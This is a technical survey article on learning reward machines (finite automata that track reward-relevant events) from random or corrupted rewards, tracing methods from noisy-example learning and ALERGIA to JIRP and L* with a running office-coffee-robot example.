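# Learning reward machines from random or corrupted rewards

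## Reward machines, random rewards and memory

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that records which important events have already happened, so that a learning agent can tell what reward its next step will bring. Reward machines are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting, observing the results and receiving numerical rewards. Programmers first wrote the machines by hand. Researchers later learned them from the agent's experience, which is harder when rewards vary by chance. If the same action earns 1 today and 0 tomorrow, the cause may be an earlier event that the machine needs a state to remember, or it may be chance, in which case adding a state is a mistake.

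### Rewards that depend on the past

The usual model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The task is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor γ shrinking later rewards. The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, earlier steps don't affect the next state or the reward.

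Q-learning, a standard learning method, depends on that assumption. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the value of the best next action. The estimates lead to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

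Many tasks break the assumption on the reward side. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) still uses the standard example, an office robot that fetches coffee and takes it to an office on a 12 by 9 grid. The robot is rewarded for reaching the office only if it has coffee, and its position alone does not reveal whether it does.

The example now has a second coffee machine and random rewards. Delivering coffee from machine A earns reward 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Delivering coffee from machine B earns 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Arriving without coffee always earns 0. The robot doesn't take another cup while it is carrying one, and it starts over after each delivery.

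A labelling function L maps each step to a label, which is the set of high-level events that happened in that step. The label is {a} when the agent reaches coffee machine A, {b} when it reaches coffee machine B, {o} when it reaches the office, and the empty set when none of these events happens. An episode is one run from the starting position to a reset, and a trace is the sequence of labels and rewards from one episode.

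The labels must record the differences that affect the reward. If the sensors reported only "coffee" for both machines, the 0.9 and the 0.7 would merge into one frequency, and no automaton that reads labels could separate them. Parac and colleagues state this requirement and then study sensors that misreport events. Unreliable rewards are a separate problem, since they can occur even when every label is correct.

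### How a reward machine restores the Markov property

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define what they call a simple reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of states, u₀ the initial one, and F a set of terminal states, which is empty for a task that never ends. The function δᵤ picks the next state from the current state and the label. The function δᵣ gives a number, the reward, for the same pair. (Their general version outputs a whole reward function in each state.)

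If every cup of coffee earned a reward of 1, two states would be enough. The machine starts in "empty-handed", where {o} gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. Either {a} or {b} gives a reward of 0 and moves the machine to "holding coffee", where {o} gives a reward of 1 and moves it back to "empty-handed".

The agent can then act on the pair (s, u), its place in the office and the state of the reward machine. The pairs form a decision process of their own, the product process. From (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Nothing in these expressions refers to earlier steps, so the reward is Markovian again, and Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original task. Q-learning needs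 just one more index:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Including the machine state makes the table bigger. Two machine states on 108 cells make 216 situations to learn about, and each further state adds 108.

A reward machine has limited memory because it has a finite number of states. One state is enough for any Markovian reward, and a hundred or so are enough to reward every hundredth delivery. But a reward machine cannot reward the robot only when it has visited A exactly as often as B, because the difference between the two counts has no upper bound.

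Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that Q-learning also converges when the reward is random, as long as it is Markovian. An agent that already has the right reward machine can average over the randomness, but learning the machine from those same rewards is harder.

### Memory or chance

Say the robot makes two deliveries in one episode, both with coffee from machine A, and ends up with this trace (leaving out the steps where nothing happens):

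| Label | {a} | {o} | {a} | {o} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot earned a reward for delivering the first cup but not the second. This happened by chance: each delivery is rewarded with probability 0.9, so the outcome has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But the robot doesn't know this, and the office might reward only one cup per episode. A reward machine with three states (no cup yet, holding the first cup, first cup delivered) would express that rule and give the trace probability 1. On this trace alone, the wrong explanation therefore has a likelihood about eleven times that of the right one.

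The same thing can happen with any single trace, because some deterministic reward machine can always reproduce it, if necessary a chain with a new state for every step. A one-state machine that gives random rewards on {o} could also have produced the trace above. A longer episode does not help by itself. Each of a thousand deliveries has a different history, so treating them as repetitions assumes that those histories make no difference. One long trace can count as evidence only with an added assumption, such as a cap on the number of states.

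The exact criterion compares futures. Two histories h and h′ can share a state if and only if, for every sequence of labels w that might come next,

P(rewards along w | h, w) = P(rewards along w | h′, w).

If the two distributions differ for some w, the histories need separate states, and the reward is history-dependent. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, state this condition for any channel that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of random outputs. They also show that the resulting states predict the outputs as well as the entire past does, and that no machine whose next state is determined by its current state, the input and the output can do so with less memory. With exact rewards, the condition reduces to the one in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In the version that *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives for automata with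 an output on every transition, two histories share a state in the smallest automaton exactly when every continuation produces the same outputs after both.

For the coffee robot, {o} is rewarded with probability 0.9 after {a} and 0.7 after {b}, so those two histories need separate states. After a delivery, rewarded or not, the robot is empty-handed again and every continuation has the same reward distribution as at the start, so one state covers both the start and the time after any delivery. The task needs three states: empty-handed, holding A's coffee, and holding B's coffee.

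The number of states needed to model the rewards does not depend on how random they are. Barnett and Crutchfield give the example of a biased coin, which produces about 0.918 bits of new randomness per toss but needs only one state, because each toss is independent of the others. A process that alternates between 0 and 1 needs two states, even though it produces no new randomness at each step.

Sometimes w has to be longer than one label. Corazza and colleagues use a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, then ore, then the market. Any single next label gives a reward of 0 whether or not the agent has equipment, and only ore followed by market distinguishes the two cases. Sequences that the environment can never produce do not count. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the related point that several reward machines can encode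 the same reward function, agreeing on all possible label sequences but differing on impossible ones.

The criterion can also require more states than an agent needs. Coffee that always earned exactly 0.9 would need its own state because its reward distribution differs from that of A's coffee, but no policy could gain by telling the two apart, since their expected rewards are equal. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines with equal expected rewards after every label sequence lead to the same optimal policy.

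Repeated visits make it possible to check the criterion. Suppose the robot goes through {a}, {o}, {a}, {o} in many separate episodes. If the last reward is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, chance is involved and no ordinary reward machine fits, because such a machine always gives the same rewards for the same sequence of labels. Comparing how often first and second cups are rewarded then tests whether memory is involved too. If second cups are rewarded about as often as first cups, the one-cup theory is wrong.

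Telling A's coffee from B's takes more deliveries. After ten of each, the difference between the two observed frequencies has a standard error of √(0.09/10 + 0.21/10) ≈ 0.17, nearly as large as the true gap of 0.2. After a hundred of each, the standard error is about 0.055, small enough for the gap to be clear. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of visits needed. More visits reduce the size of the difference that could remain undetected, but no number of them proves that two histories are alike.

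### Where the randomness comes from

The machine's own transitions may be random. Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, give the coffee machine a 10% chance of malfunctioning and producing weak coffee, which the office rejects. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, mention access cards that need several swipes. The label is the same each time, but the task's progress differs. Random transitions can also carry luck forward. If machine A sometimes breaks and then stays broken, a 0 on this delivery predicts a 0 on the next, which is why the history in the criterion has to include past rewards as well as labels. (When Dohmen and colleagues define what it means for a machine to encode a reward function, they exclude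 this case: given the labels so far, each reward must be an independent draw.)

With random outputs, by contrast, the reward machine's memory changes predictably and only the reward is random. In the mining task, the price of the ore depends on its purity and on the market, and a bad price today does not affect later prices.

A reward is corrupted when a fault in measurement or reporting makes the observed reward differ from the true one. Suppose the office is happy with every cup, so the true reward for coffee is always 1, but the rating keypad turns 10% of the ratings for A's coffee and 30% of those for B's into zeros. The robot then receives rewards with the same distribution as before. A reward machine for the true reward now needs only two states, with and without coffee, but no amount of this data can distinguish this case from the earlier one. Methods for corrupted rewards therefore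 start from an assumption about the fault.

### Two machines for random rewards

Dohmen and colleagues introduced the probabilistic reward machine (PRM), in which transitions are random. A function τ(y, ℓ, y′) gives the probability that label ℓ moves the machine from state y to state y′, and each such transition has a fixed reward from a finite set. Corazza and colleagues first published the stochastic reward machine (SRM) in 2022. In an SRM, the current state and label determine the next state, and the machine outputs a probability distribution from which the environment draws the reward.

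Here is the coffee task as a PRM. "Empty*" has the same outgoing arrows as "empty", and labels without an arrow leave the state unchanged and give a reward of 0.

```
             {a} / 0              {o}, prob. 0.9 / 1
          +----------> [holds A] --------------------> [empty*]
          |                 |     {o}, prob. 0.1 / 0
          |                 +------------------------> [empty]
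[empty] --+
          |                       {o}, prob. 0.7 / 1
          +----------> [holds B] --------------------> [empty*]
             {b} / 0        |     {o}, prob. 0.3 / 0
                            +------------------------> [empty]
```

And as an SRM:

```
             {a} / 0              {o} / 1 with prob. 0.9, else 0
          +----------> [holds A] --------------------------------> [empty]
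[empty] --+
          |                       {o} / 1 with prob. 0.7, else 0
          +----------> [holds B] --------------------------------> [empty]
             {b} / 0
```

The PRM has one more state. Its reward is a function of the old state, the label and the new state, so a rewarded delivery and an unrewarded one must end in different states, even though the robot is empty-handed in both. A PRM could instead make the random draw at the coffee machine, with one state for a good cup and one for a weak cup. This would take one fewer state, but the robot could not tell which of the two states the PRM was in until the delivery. Dohmen and colleagues call a PRM reward-deterministic when the state, label and reward together determine the next state, and their learning algorithm always returns a reward-deterministic PRM.

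Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, consider the finite set of reward values the PRM's main restriction. An SRM can represent a price that may fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, which a PRM cannot. But because an SRM's state depends only on labels, it cannot represent the coffee machine that breaks without a label indicating it. Bourel and colleagues allow random transitions and random outputs in one machine. The product process also works for all of these machines. Where the machine's transitions are random, τ multiplies the environment's transition probabilities.

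### Wrongly added and wrongly merged states

A wrongly added state separates histories that behave alike. The one-cup theory contains such a state, "first cup delivered", which differs from "empty-handed" only because of a single unlucky delivery. A wrongly merged state joins histories that behave differently, so a needed state is missing. This happens when a reward machine has one "holding coffee" state for both kinds of coffee. Its delivery reward averages 0.8 if the robot uses both coffee machines equally often, but the average changes with how often the robot uses each one, because the reward is no longer Markovian in the product. An agent relying on this reward machine would fetch coffee from whichever coffee machine is nearer.

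What counts as an error depends on what the learned machine is compared with. The PRM's second empty-handed state is a duplicate required by reward-determinism, so a fair count compares a learned machine with the smallest correct one of the same type. With the faulty keypad, separate states for A's and B's coffee are correct for the observed rewards but not for the true ones.

Reducing one of these errors also makes the other more likely. A learner that requires strong evidence before it separates two histories will probably merge A's and B's coffee after ten deliveries of each, but one that separates them at the first sign of a difference will eventually create extra states because of chance variation in the rewards.

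## Learning automata from noisy and random data, 1988–2016

Researchers in grammatical inference, the study of learning automata and grammars from example strings, had to choose whether to explain variation in their data by memory or by chance long before anyone learned a reward machine. Early methods counted how often a candidate rule contradicted the data. Later methods compared what tended to follow different histories, which is closer to what random rewards require.

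### Answers flipped by chance

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied how to learn an unknown rule from random examples when some of the yes-or-no answers are wrong. Each answer is flipped independently with probability η, which is below one half because at one half the answers carry no information. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples.

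Without noise, learning a rule from examples is easy. Given N candidate rules, one of which is correct, (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that any rule agreeing with all of them has error at most ε. With noise, a single flipped label can rule out every candidate. Some reward machine can always reproduce a given trace, so a reward machine learner still finds a perfect fit, but the machine it finds has extra states.

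Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. Take a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of examples. It disagrees with the observed answer if the rule is wrong and the answer is intact, or if the rule is right and chance has flipped the answer. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees at rate η. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε disagrees at rate η + ε(1 − 2η). Noise has shrunk the gap between them from ε to ε(1 − 2η), and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with one over its square. The sample bound that follows from their proof is

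m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

A learner that doesn't know η can use an upper bound on it, provided that bound is below one half. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is 1.6 when noise flips 10% of the answers, 25 at 40%, and 2,500 at 49%. Laird had already found a better bound in 1987, with 1/ε in place of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a more general bound, which still contains the squared noise factor.

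The bound can be applied roughly to reward machines by treating each episode as one example and its final reward, 0 or 1, as the answer. There are (2n)^(nk) deterministic machines with n states, k labels and a reward of 0 or 1 on each transition. With three states and three labels, there are about 10 million machines, and the bound is about 24,800 episodes for ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.3. With ten states, there are about 10³² times as many machines, but the bound increases less than fivefold.

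The search is a much bigger obstacle than the amount of data needed. Angluin and Laird prove that minimizing disagreements is NP-complete even for rules that only require some set of variables to be true. But they also find an efficient method for a richer class of logical formulas, which tests the clauses of a formula one at a time instead of comparing whole formulas. State merging is similar, but it tests pairs of states instead of clauses.

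They also show how to estimate the noise rate. No rule has an expected disagreement rate below η, so the lowest rate among the candidates is an estimate of η. But this works only if the true rule is among the candidates. Suppose every cup of coffee brought to the office earns exactly 1, the robot has coffee on 30% of its visits, and the learner considers only one-state machines. The best of these always predicts 0 and is wrong on 30% of visits. The learner would estimate a noise rate of 0.3, even though the rewards have no noise and the errors come from the missing state.

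Noise that varies between examples can cause a different error, in which a false rule fits the data better than the true one. The faulty keypad that zeroes 10% of the ratings for A's coffee and 30% of those for B's does not cause this error, because both rates are below one half and the true rule still has the fewest expected disagreements. If the keypad zeroed 60% of B's ratings, the rule "B's coffee earns nothing" would fit better than the true rule. Angluin and Laird give an example in which the average noise rate is only 0.492 but a false rule still fits better, because the rate for one kind of example is 0.6.

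Counting disagreements cannot distinguish random rewards that have the same most likely value. A's coffee earns 1 with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.7, so the best single prediction is 1 for both. The rule with the fewest disagreements therefore puts them in one state, however many deliveries the robot makes. This is a mistake if the office's rewards really are random, though it is correct if the 0.9 and 0.7 come from a faulty keypad.

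### ALERGIA

In 1994, Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published ALERGIA, which learns a probabilistic automaton from strings. Each state of the automaton emits the next symbol at random, and that symbol determines the next state. The coffee task can be put in this form by writing a or b for the cup the robot picks up, and 1 or 0 for the reward at delivery. In an example with 200 one-delivery episodes, 100 with each kind of coffee, the robot earns 90 rewards with A's and 70 with B's.

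ALERGIA first builds a prefix tree, which has a node for every beginning of a string and counts the episodes that pass through it:

```
root (200) --+-- a (100) --+-- a1 (90)
             |             +-- a0 (10)
             |
             +-- b (100) --+-- b1 (70)
                           +-- b0 (30)
```

The tree gives every history its own state, so it starts with all the wrongly added states the data allow, and the rest of the algorithm removes them. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which "red" nodes are states the algorithm has decided to keep and "blue" nodes are the immediate successors of red ones. At the start only the root is red. ALERGIA takes the first blue node in alphabetical order and compares it with the red nodes. It merges the blue node with a red node if the two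 pass the test, and turns the blue node red if it passes with none of them. ALERGIA repeats this until no blue nodes are left, then calculates the transition probabilities from the counts.

The test compares how often each symbol comes next. If a symbol follows f of the N visits to one node and f′ of the N′ visits to the other, the nodes differ when

|f/N − f′/N′| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′).

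The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, a frequency estimated from N observations differs from the true probability by more than √(ln(2/α)/(2N)) with probability at most α. The test computes this margin for each of the two nodes and uses the sum as its threshold. If the true probabilities are equal, the observed frequencies differ by more than the threshold with probability at most 2α. A smaller α raises the threshold, which leads to more merging.

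With α = 0.05, the first factor is 1.358. Node a clearly differs from the root, since a reward of 1 comes next in 90% of visits to a and never at the root. Node b differs from the root in the same way. The gap between a and b is 0.20, which is below the threshold of 1.358 × (1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.27, so they pass.

ALERGIA then runs the same test on their successors, a1 against b1 and a0 against b0, and on those nodes' successors in turn. Two nodes are compatible only if every such pair passes. Testing successors matters for tasks such as the mining example, where the difference appears only two labels later. Here the episodes end after one delivery, so there can be no later difference.

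To merge the nodes, ALERGIA redirects the arrow that led to b so that it leads to a. It then folds b's subtree into a's and adds the counts, giving 160 rewarded deliveries and 40 unrewarded ones. The merged "holding coffee" state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and is the same wrongly merged state as in the earlier example. With 400 deliveries of each coffee at the same rates (360 and 280 rewards), the threshold falls to 0.14 and ALERGIA keeps the two states separate.

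The mistake at 100 deliveries comes more from the test than from the data. A gap of 0.20 is more than three and a half standard errors, so an ordinary comparison of two proportions would separate the nodes. The Hoeffding test doesn't, partly because its inequality has to hold for any probability, including 0.5, where frequencies vary most. It also adds the two margins, as if both frequencies were off by the maximum in opposite directions. An observed gap of 0.20 exceeds the threshold only when there are at least about 185 deliveries of each kind.

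With very little data, ALERGIA always merges nodes. If two nodes have seven visits each, the threshold is above 1, so no difference in frequency can exceed it. This affects the recursive comparisons most, because deeper nodes have fewer visits. If each of three steps has two equally likely outcomes, 800 visits to a node leave about 100 for each node three steps later. ALERGIA is therefore more likely to miss a needed state when the difference appears only after several steps.

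A wrong merge can also affect later decisions, since ALERGIA never splits a merged state. Some versions of the algorithm pool the counts of merged nodes for use in later tests. Pooling gives those tests more data, but Mao and colleagues point out that two samples are no longer independent once the algorithm has selected them for their similarity. They run every test on the original tree instead. In their experiments, the choice made little difference to the learned models.

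According to Clark and Thollard, Carrasco and Oncina (1999), in *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time*, proposed a proof that methods of this kind identify the automaton's structure in the limit with probability one. Such a result gives no way to tell when a learner has seen enough data. *Learning Stochastic Finite Automata* (2004) proves that exact identification from a polynomial amount of data is impossible, although approximate learning is possible under a suitable measure of error.

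### Noisy parity

Some automata are hard to learn even approximately. Suppose the robot walks past 100 lamps, each on or off at random, and then receives a reward that depends only on a hidden subset of the lamps. The reward is 1 with probability 0.9 if an odd number of lamps in the subset are on, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The automaton needs about two states per lamp, "odd so far" and "even so far", and only a lit lamp in the subset changes the parity.

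In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (1994), Kearns, Mansour and colleagues use this two-track construction to turn noisy parity into a problem of learning automata. In noisy parity, the learner has to find a hidden subset of bit positions from example strings labeled with the parity of those bits, where some labels are flipped. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this, although solving linear equations works when there is no noise.

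A wrong subset gives the wrong parity half the time, so by Angluin and Laird's argument about 900 episodes are enough to pick out the right one with 95% confidence. The obstacle is computation. There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 10³⁰, and with every known method the search time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of lamps.

State merging does badly here because the next lamp is on half the time on either track, so the two tracks produce the same frequencies until the reward arrives. To compare the rewards that follow two histories, the learner needs episodes in which both are followed by the same remaining lamps. But after 30 lamps there are a billion possible histories, and most of those that occur in a million episodes occur only once. The merge test can't distinguish two nodes that were each visited once, so the learner merges states even when the reward depends on the difference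 between them.

A better frequency test won't solve this. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem* describes parity as efficiently learnable from noiseless data but provably not learnable by statistical query algorithms, which use only estimates of how often examples have some property. ALERGIA's counts are estimates of this kind.

Kearns and colleagues prove that if noisy parity is hard to learn, no efficient algorithm can learn all probabilistic automata well enough to calculate the probability of a string. Someone with such an automaton could find the parity for a sequence of bits by checking whether a 1 or a 0 is more likely to follow it. The proof doesn't rule out an efficient learner that generates similar strings without being able to calculate their probabilities, but an agent needs those probabilities to predict its reward.

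The hardness of noisy parity is still an assumption, but it has held up for a long time. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) still treats noisy parity as a landmark problem, and shows that learning distributions that depend on only a few variables is computationally equivalent to it.

### A minimum difference between states

Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, get a guarantee by letting the amount of data depend on how different the states are. Each state q gives every complete continuation w a probability P_q(w). The automaton has distinguishability μ if, for every pair of states q and q′, at least one continuation satisfies

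|P_q(w) − P_q′(w)| ≥ μ.

Once identical states have been merged, every automaton of this kind has a positive μ, so the condition excludes none of them, but those with a small μ are hard to learn. In the single-delivery coffee task μ is 0.2, the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. If every episode includes a second delivery, with either coffee machine equally likely, the largest difference between A's and B's first cups falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, because w must cover the rest of the episode. With the lamps, the difference is 0.8 halved once for each lamp still to come, or about 10⁻³⁰ near the start.

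Their algorithm builds the automaton outwards from the start state instead of shrinking a tree. In each round it draws a fresh set of strings and follows them through the graph built so far. When a string leaves the graph, the algorithm stores the remainder with a candidate node at the exit. Once a candidate has at least m₀ remainders, the algorithm compares their distribution with the one stored at each existing node. If the two distributions differ by at most μ/2 on every continuation, it treats the candidate as the same state as that node and adds an arrow to the node. If no node is that close, it adds a new state.

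The cut-off of μ/2 works because m₀ is large enough that, with high probability, each observed distribution differs from the true one by less than μ/4. Two samples from the same state then differ by less than μ/2, while two samples from different states differ by more than μ/2 because their true distributions are at least μ apart.

This also changes how rare histories are handled. ALERGIA merges a rarely visited node into the first red node with which it passes the compatibility test. Clark and Thollard's algorithm doesn't compare such nodes, and sends any that remain at the end to a single catch-all state. Rare states are still merged wrongly, but only with each other, and the proof bounds how much they can add to the total error.

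The proof measures that error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that happens. This measure also requires a bound on the expected length of strings, because a state that the automaton rarely enters but then stays in for a very long time could otherwise add a large error without ever appearing in the sample. Given these bounds, the data and computing time needed grow only polynomially.

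A polynomial bound can still require an enormous number of visits. For the single-delivery coffee task, the part of the formula for m₀ that makes state comparisons reliable comes to about 3,100 visits at 95% confidence. The part that keeps the estimated probabilities accurate comes to over 30 billion if the divergence is to stay below 0.1. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but it should not be read as recommending a sample size.

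The learner also requires a value for μ, which would normally be a guess. If μ is set to 0.5 for the coffee task, the cut-off is 0.25 and the learner merges A's and B's coffee no matter how much data it has. If μ is set to 0.05, the learner can keep them apart, but comparing states requires at least sixteen times as many visits as with the correct value.

### When the agent chooses what happens

ALERGIA and Clark and Thollard's algorithm learn the probability of whole strings. In reinforcement learning, part of each string depends on the agent's own choices. Suppose the robot goes to machine A on 50 of 100 occasions at the start of an episode, but on 80 of 100 after its first delivery. The gap of 0.30 is above ALERGIA's threshold of 0.27, so the algorithm assigns the two situations to different states. The robot is empty-handed in both and the same rewards are available, so the extra state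 reflects only the robot's choices, not the office.

In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012), Mao, Chen and colleagues extended the method to systems that alternate between inputs and outputs, and the 2016 paper analyses the extension in more detail. Their algorithm, IOAlergia, treats inputs as free choices and estimates probabilities only for outputs. For a reward machine, the label can serve as the input and the reward as the output, so that each node of the tree counts how often each reward followed each label.

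The merge test runs the same Hoeffding test separately for each input. For {o}, it compares how often {o} earned 1 after each of the two histories, where N is the number of times {o} occurred after that history. How often the robot chose A no longer matters. The recursion follows pairs of successors that share both input and output, and merging adds the counts for each input.

In the learned automaton, the current state, the input and the output together determine the next state, a condition that Dohmen and colleagues call reward-determinism in a probabilistic reward machine. IOAlergia also attaches outputs to states and merges only nodes with the same output, so it distinguishes "empty-handed after a reward" from "empty-handed after no reward". Mao and colleagues note that models with outputs on states can need up to *k* times as many states as models with outputs on transitions, where *k*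 is the number of different outputs. They still put outputs on states because existing verification tools use models of this form.

Separating inputs from outputs removes the extra states that come from the agent's habits, but the agent's choices still limit what the test can detect. If the robot delivers A's coffee 100 times and B's only 25 times, the threshold rises to 0.41, twice the true gap. A robot that already prefers A's coffee will collect less of the evidence needed to give B's coffee its own state.

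Noisy parity is hard to learn when the lamps are random, but it becomes easy if the learner can set them itself. The robot can turn on one lamp, leave the others off and look at the reward, which is 1 with probability 0.9 if that lamp matters and 0.1 if it doesn't. Twenty tries per lamp, or 2,000 episodes in all, would almost certainly reveal which lamps matter. IOAlergia can't plan such experiments, because it works from a fixed set of traces.

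## Reward machine learners that assume exact rewards, 2018–2021

When Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, a programmer wrote the machine and gave it to the agent. They argued that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. Their algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate table of Q-values for each machine state. After every step it updates all the tables, using the machine to work out what that step would have earned in each state. For example, a robot that walks to the office without coffee also learns what the walk would have been worth if it had been carrying coffee.

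But often nobody knows the machine in advance. In 2019 and 2020 several groups published methods for learning it from the agent's traces. Most of these methods look for a machine that reproduces every observed reward exactly. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) still describes the problem this way for agents that can see their rewards.

### JIRP

Xu, Gavran and colleagues introduced one of these methods, JIRP, in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. JIRP always has a current guess at the machine, the hypothesis H, and a sample X of traces that contradicted earlier guesses. It repeats four steps:

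1. The agent runs an episode of QRM with H and records the labels λ and the rewards ρ.
2. JIRP runs H on λ. If the output is exactly ρ, the agent goes on to the next episode.
3. If the output differs from ρ anywhere, the trace is a counterexample, and JIRP adds it to X.
4. JIRP finds a smallest machine that reproduces every trace in X, makes it the new H, and resets the Q-values.

Suppose every cup of coffee earns exactly 1, and the first hypothesis has one state and always outputs 0. The robot delivers a cup, producing labels {a}, {o} and rewards 0, 1. This is a counterexample, and the smallest machine that fits it has one state and outputs 1 on {o}. Next the robot visits the office without coffee and earns 0, which contradicts the new hypothesis. One state is no longer enough, because the machine must output 0 on {o} at the start and 1 on {o} after {a}.

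A two-state machine fits both traces, but the traces don't determine which state it enters after a delivery. It might stay in "holding coffee" and predict a reward for a second visit without a new cup. This error, a wrongly merged state, lasts until the robot makes such a visit and receives no reward.

### Turning the search into a logic problem

To find the smallest machine, JIRP uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Neider (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, writes out the formula for a machine with n states. It has three kinds of variables:

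- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from state p to state q.
- o(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine outputs reward r when it reads ℓ in state p.
- x(λ, p) is true if the machine is in state p after reading λ, where λ is the beginning of some label sequence in the sample.

Some constraints ensure that the variables describe a deterministic machine. For each state p and label ℓ, exactly one d(p, ℓ, q) and exactly one o(p, ℓ, r) must be true. Each observed beginning λ must lead to exactly one state, and the empty sequence must lead to the initial state.

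The other constraints connect the machine to the data. For every observed beginning λ followed by a label ℓ and a reward r, and for all states p and q,

x(λ, p) ∧ d(p, ℓ, q) → x(λℓ, q)

x(λ, p) → o(p, ℓ, r).

The first line makes the machine follow its own transitions along each trace. The second requires its output to equal the observed reward, and it is the only constraint linking the machine's outputs to the data. It allows no margin of error, so a machine that outputs 1.0 where the agent received 0.9 violates it just as much as one that outputs 50.

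For the two coffee traces and n = 1, both the empty sequence and {a} lead to the only state, p. The empty-handed visit requires o(p, {o}, 0) and the delivery requires o(p, {o}, 1), but only one can be true, so the formula has no solution. With n = 2, the solver can remove the conflict by assigning {a} to a second state.

JIRP first searches for a one-state machine that fits the sample, and adds one state each time the solver shows that none exists. The first machine it finds therefore has as few states as possible. Deciding whether any n-state machine fits a sample is NP-complete, so this search becomes slow on large problems.

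Xu and colleagues therefore used a faster method in their experiments, adapted from RPNI, an older state-merging algorithm. Like ALERGIA, it starts from a tree of the observed histories and merges nodes. ALERGIA allows a difference in frequencies, but this method undoes any merge that makes even one reward wrong. It doesn't always find the smallest machine, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

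On four office tasks, the agent reached an optimal policy within 150,000 steps, while two methods without a learned machine reached about 60% of the optimal reward in 200,000 steps. The agent slipped sideways on 10% of its moves in these tests, but its rewards were exact. Slipping doesn't affect the learned machine, because the labels record what the agent actually reached.

### Why the machine has to be minimal

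The convergence proof for the SAT version depends on the hypothesis always being a smallest machine consistent with the traces in X. The true machine reproduces all of these traces, so the hypothesis can't have more states than the true machine. With finitely many possible rewards, there are finitely many machines up to that size. Each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis, so the hypothesis must eventually stop changing.

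The final hypothesis must also agree with the true machine on every label sequence that can occur. Otherwise, an agent with long enough episodes would eventually produce a counterexample. For an environment with |M| states and a true machine with |A| states, the proof requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps. This is about 2 × 10³³ steps for 108 cells and two machine states, while the office experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps.

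The first step of the proof fails when rewards are random. No deterministic machine reproduces all the rewards, so there is no true machine whose size limits the size of the hypothesis.

### Asking questions, and predicting observations

JIRP depends on counterexamples turning up, whereas L*, which Angluin published in 1987, uses two kinds of query to get the data it needs. A membership query returns the answer for one chosen sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and returns a counterexample if it isn't. L* keeps a list of test continuations and treats two histories as reaching the same state if every test gives the same answer after both. The same comparison of futures defines the states of a reward machine, except that L* uses one answer for each test.

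Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, let the agent answer L*'s membership queries by acting them out. If the agent can't produce the requested sequence after a set number of attempts, their program records "no reward". In one test, on a grid where moves succeeded only 60% of the time, L* slowly built a large automaton that overfitted the map. They attribute this to the poor quality of the answers. The rewards the agent did receive were exact.

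A random reward would have a similar effect. After delivering A's coffee, the robot is in the same situation as at the start, so L* should assign both to one state. But the two answers to the test "fetch another cup from A and deliver it" differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a single difference makes L* create a new state. With ten such tests, the probability of a wrongly added state is 86%. Gaon and Brafman assume deterministic rewards and list random rewards as an open problem, because they are hard to distinguish from rewards that depend on history.

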